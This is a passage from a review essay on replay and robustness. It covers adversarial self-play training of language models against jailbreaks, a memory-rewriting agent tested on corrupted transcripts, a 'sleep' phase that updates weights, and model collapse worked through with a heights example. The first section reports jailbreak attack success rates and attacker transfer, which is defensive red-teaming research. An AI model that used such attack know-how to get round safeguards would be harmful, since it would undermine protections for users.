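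| Multi-turn attacks | 95% | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| Harmless requests answered | 94.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

The gains shrink as the attacks become less like the training data. DACE cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by 63 percentage points, but that of multi-turn attacks by only 16, leaving it at about 80%. Training covered only single messages, so the multi-turn result is good evidence that the robustness transfers, but only to a limited extent.

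The differences between the three methods are less certain. Yu and colleagues took the figures for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC from the MAGIC paper. For Llama, the Self-RedTeam figures match Liu and colleagues' own to three decimal places, but the figures for the original model don't, so that part of the comparison probably mixes two test set-ups. The judge for the WildJailbreak row is the same model that supplied DACE's training reward, though Yu and colleagues report that DACE's advantage over MAGIC remained with two other judges, and GPT-4o judged the unseen attack programs. DACE also differs from MAGIC in both its attacker's reward and its replay, so we can't tell from the comparison how much replay contributes.

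A defender's success against the attacker it trained with is weak evidence of robustness. Yu and colleagues tested MAGIC's attacker on four models it hadn't trained against. Its average success rate fell from 44% halfway through training to 14% at the end, below the 33% achieved by an untrained attacker. A defender may resist such an attacker only because the attacker is weak, as happened with the weak attacks on image classifiers. DACE's attacker reached 68% on the same four models, but it succeeded against its own defenders at most 3.4% of the time during training, far less often than the unseen programs did.

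All of these experiments used open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial models of 2026.

### Rewriting a memory from a corrupted day

Hoel's hypothesis concerns distortions that aren't aimed at a weakness, unlike self-play, which uses text designed to cause errors. The hypothesis predicts that distorted replay only slightly reduces performance on memorised material and improves it in new situations. Zou (2026) tested this prediction in *Can an LLM dream?* on an agent that rewrites its memory every night.

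The agent is Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial language model released in 2026, and its weights never change. It stores what it learns in a text memory, a list of items that each have a one-line summary, some details and an importance score. The model reads the whole memory every morning. At night it reads the day's transcript and adds, updates or merges items.

Each of the ten simulated days contains about 130,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), roughly as much language as an American reads or hears in a day. Most of the conversation comes from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. The memory can hold 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth, so the agent has to leave most things out. Zou based these limits on how much people recall of past days.

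Before each nightly rewrite, a program corrupted 5, 10, 20 or 40% of the turns (single messages) in one of two ways. *Detail corruption* made a turn wrong but plausible, for example by asking which state grows the most cherries where the original said peaches. It also replaced some turns with ones the same speaker had said on an earlier day. *Random-text corruption* replaced half of the selected turns with passages from *Moby-Dick* and scattered words from the novel through the other half. These eight conditions, plus an uncorrupted rewrite and a memory that only kept the latest turns, made ten. Zou ran each on the same three conversation histories, for 30 runs.

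After the last night, the agent answered 84 questions per history from memory. Of these, 22 required facts from more than one conversation. The table gives the average over the three histories and the standard deviation.

| Condition | Recall | Recall across conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 14 ± 4% | 0 ± 0% |
| Clean rewrite | 76 ± 5% | 71 ± 7% |
| False details, 5% of turns | 76 ± 5% | 67 ± 9% |
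| False details, 10% | 71 ± 2% | 61 ± 5% |
| False details, 20% | 69 ± 2% | 59 ± 5% |
| False details, 40% | 60 ± 4% | 45 ± 5% |
| Random text, 5% | 78 ± 4% | 76 ± 3% |
| Random text, 10% | 77 ± 5% | 74 ± 13% |
| Random text, 20% | 70 ± 5% | 61 ± 17% |
| Random text, 40% | 76 ± 3% | 73 ± 12% |

A separate test measured transfer to new tasks. Each history revealed 12 facts about the user only indirectly. One such fact is that the user never has more than about 15 minutes at a time, which becomes clear when they leave a plant half repotted with its roots exposed. An agent that has learned this should split a later task into short parts. With a clean memory, the agent acted on 64% of the facts in tasks similar to the original conversations and 53% in different ones. With a corrupted memory, it acted on 53–64% and 36–44%, respectively.

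No kind or amount of corruption improved transfer to different tasks, and all eight corrupted conditions scored below the clean one. This is weaker evidence of harm than eight independent comparisons would be, because the conditions share one clean baseline. That baseline has a standard deviation of 17 points, so a lucky clean run would make all eight look worse.

### Why false details did more damage than random text

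The model detected the random text. In one run with 40% random text, the memory contained no words from *Moby-Dick* and 112 notes marking something as corrupted, although the instructions never mentioned corruption. In a run with 40% false details, the memory contained one such note.

Many answers appeared in more than one turn of the transcript. When some of those turns were corrupted and at least one was left intact, the agent answered 79% of the questions correctly if the corruption was random text, but only 40% if it was false details. With the clean rewrite, it answered 75% correctly. The agent often chose a plausible false detail over a correct one elsewhere in the transcript, whereas random text gave it no competing answer.

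Random text also destroyed less information than the 40% suggests. Half of the affected turns only had words added, so the original message was still readable. Random text replaced every turn containing the answer for just 23 of the 252 questions. The agent got 8 of these right, compared with 12 after the clean rewrite, a difference of only 1.6 points of recall across all 252 questions.

The squared-error model from the section on data augmentation shows why a false detail is a different kind of noise. Bishop's result is about noise $\xi$ in the input, with the target $t$ left alone. If the noise $\eta$ is in the target instead, with mean $b$ and variance $\tau^2$, the average loss is

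$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big(f(x)-t-\eta\big)^2=\big(f(x)-t-b\big)^2+\tau^2$$

This noise doesn't penalize the gradient, so it doesn't make the function smoother. If $b$ is zero, the noise adds only a constant to the expected loss, and the errors average out with enough examples. With a single example they can't average out, and a flexible model learns $t+\eta$. If $b$ is not zero, the errors lean one way, and the model learns $t+b$ no matter how many examples it gets.

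In perturbed dreaming, the program covers part of the picture but leaves the stored code, which is the target, intact. In Zou's agent, a night's transcript is both the input to the rewrite and the only record of what is true, so changing a detail in it also changes the target. The comparison is loose because Zou's agent doesn't minimise a squared error.

A correct target isn't enough to improve transfer, though. Random text left most of the facts in memory correct, but transfer didn't improve. Zou suggests that the model had been trained on so much text before the experiment that it could filter out the random text as noise, whereas Hoel's theory is about a learner that has only its own experience to learn from. The agent's ability to apply a fact probably also came from this earlier training, though the experiment doesn't test that.

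The study therefore provides little evidence about dreams in animals, or about networks whose weights change at night. It covers only one model, and a model that didn't recognise *Moby-Dick* as out of place might have stored it. Each history has 12 transfer facts, so each fact is worth 8 points and a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed. The corruption also affected the few conversations that revealed those facts, and any benefit would have had to outweigh that loss. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote most of the false details, which may have made them unusually convincing to the same model. Zou plans to fine-tune a small open model every night on clean or corrupted transcripts, which would be a much more direct test.

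### A sleep phase that changes the weights

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, do change the weights. Their model has blocks that update at different rates. In the first of its two sleep stages, *memory consolidation*, the model adds a small set of new weights to a slower block before a faster block is overwritten. It trains only the new weights, to make the updated model's outputs match the old model's on text that the two versions generate.

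The second stage is *dreaming*. The model reads a passage and writes several new texts based on it. A separate copy of the model trains on each text, and the text earns a reward if its copy does better on a test. The model then learns to write more texts like the rewarded ones. The model consists partly of small subnetworks called experts and normally uses only the most relevant ones. During dreaming, it also uses one chosen at random, a perturbation meant to bring in unrelated knowledge.

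Behrouz and colleagues tested whether the model could then answer questions about the passages without access to them. The rows without the random expert or without dreaming appear to show the full version with that component removed.

| Training | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| On the passages only | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method with self-written text | 46.7% | 43.2% |
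| Full sleep phase | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Without the random expert | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Dreaming added 13 points with one passage and 10 with 200, while the random expert added only about 1. Most of the gain came from the extra text, which was selected for its results, and little came from the perturbation. This is one of the few studies that can separate the two effects.

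But Behrouz and colleagues don't measure robustness in the sense used here. Their tests cover retention of old tasks, learning new facts and languages, long documents, mathematics and puzzles, but not corrupted inputs or adversarial prompts. When they call the model robust, they mostly mean that it resists forgetting or copes with longer texts. Their closest test requires the model to find and combine facts scattered through up to 10 million tokens of other text, which it did almost perfectly after fine-tuning on that task. Irrelevant text is a kind of corruption, but the model had trained on the same kind, and they compare it with other designs, not with the same model without sleep.

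They also warn that a model that keeps improving itself this way may forget what it knew. Consolidation comes first partly to reduce that risk.

### How repeated training on a model's own output goes wrong

*Model collapse* is the gradual loss of information about real data when each new model trains on text or images generated by the previous one. Rare cases usually disappear first. Zou's agent is less exposed to this because it gets a new transcript every day and keeps old items unless it edits them. With clean rewriting, its recall showed no downward trend for facts up to ten nights old.

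A simple model of people's heights shows how collapse works. Suppose real heights follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance is 100 cm².

1. Measure $n=100$ people and compute the mean and variance of their heights.
2. Draw 100 artificial heights from a Gaussian with that mean and variance.
3. Throw away the old heights, compute the mean and variance of the new ones, and repeat.

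The variance here is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so on average this comes out too small:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_{k+1}^2\big]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\sigma_k^2\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_k^2\big]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^k\sigma_0^2$$

The average variance falls by only 1% per round, but that brings it down to about 37 after 100 rounds and 0.7 after 500. At a variance of 37, only about 1 person in 2,000 would be taller than 190 cm if the mean hadn't moved, compared with 1 in 44 at the start.

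Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the variance from shrinking on average, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves it 1% lower. In a typical run, the variance drops from 100 to about 36 after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 100. With the uncorrected formula, a typical run drops to about 13. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which treats repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters, likewise finds that biased estimates speed up collapse.

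The mean also drifts. With the uncorrected formula, all the heights eventually become the same. After hundreds of rounds, that shared value is typically as far from 170 cm as the height of one person picked at random, so it is about as informative as a single measurement.

### What prevents collapse

If 10 of the 100 heights in each round are instead new measurements of real people, the same kind of calculation gives an average variance that levels off at about 95. Random errors still shift the estimates, but the real heights keep moving them back toward the true values.

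Another option is to keep everything. Each round then adds 100 artificial heights to all the earlier ones, including the original measurements, and fits the whole collection. New heights make up a smaller and smaller share, so the proportion of the variance lost in round $k$ is only about $1/(nk^2)$. Added up over infinitely many rounds, that is

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1{k^2}=\frac{\pi^2}{6n}\approx1.6\%$$

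The average variance never falls below about 98. But the artificial heights haven't improved anything, since fitting only the 100 real measurements gives an average variance of 99.

Real models are harder to analyse, and researchers still disagree about when they collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and reports that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training is stable when the first model is accurate enough and the share of real data stays high. It also cites a result that collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), replacing data and accumulating it can lead to very different results,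 but even accumulation prevents collapse only under further mathematical conditions.

Part of the disagreement may be over whether "collapse" means that the spread of the data vanishes or that the model does worse than one trained on the real data alone. In the heights example, accumulation prevents only the first, because 98 is still less than 99. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the second problem in real models, where too much accumulated synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

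On the web, the amounts of human-written and synthetic text both keep growing. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates this by adding new human-written text at every stage while synthetic text accumulates, so the share of human-written text falls from 100% to 15% over six stages. It then counts how many rounds pass before a model's performance drops below a threshold. This setup is closer to how developers work than discarding all the old data, and performance declines more slowly, which gives developers time to notice.

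Filtering the synthetic data is another common remedy, but a bad filter makes the problem worse. Suppose the program discards every artificial height more than two standard deviations from the mean because it looks implausible. The filter alone removes 23% of the variance per round, compared with 1% from sampling, and only about 7% is left after ten rounds. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 result that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse. A filter that favours typical text would similarly remove unusual phrasings and rare facts, and a model trained without them is likely to perform worse on unusual inputs.

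A filter can help if it uses information the generator lacks. A program that checks a proof or runs a piece of code can reject wrong answers without rejecting unusual ones. Behrouz and colleagues' reward works similarly, because it keeps a text only if the copy of the model trained on it does better on questions with known answers. The generated images in adversarial training mostly avoid the problem, because no later generator learns from them.
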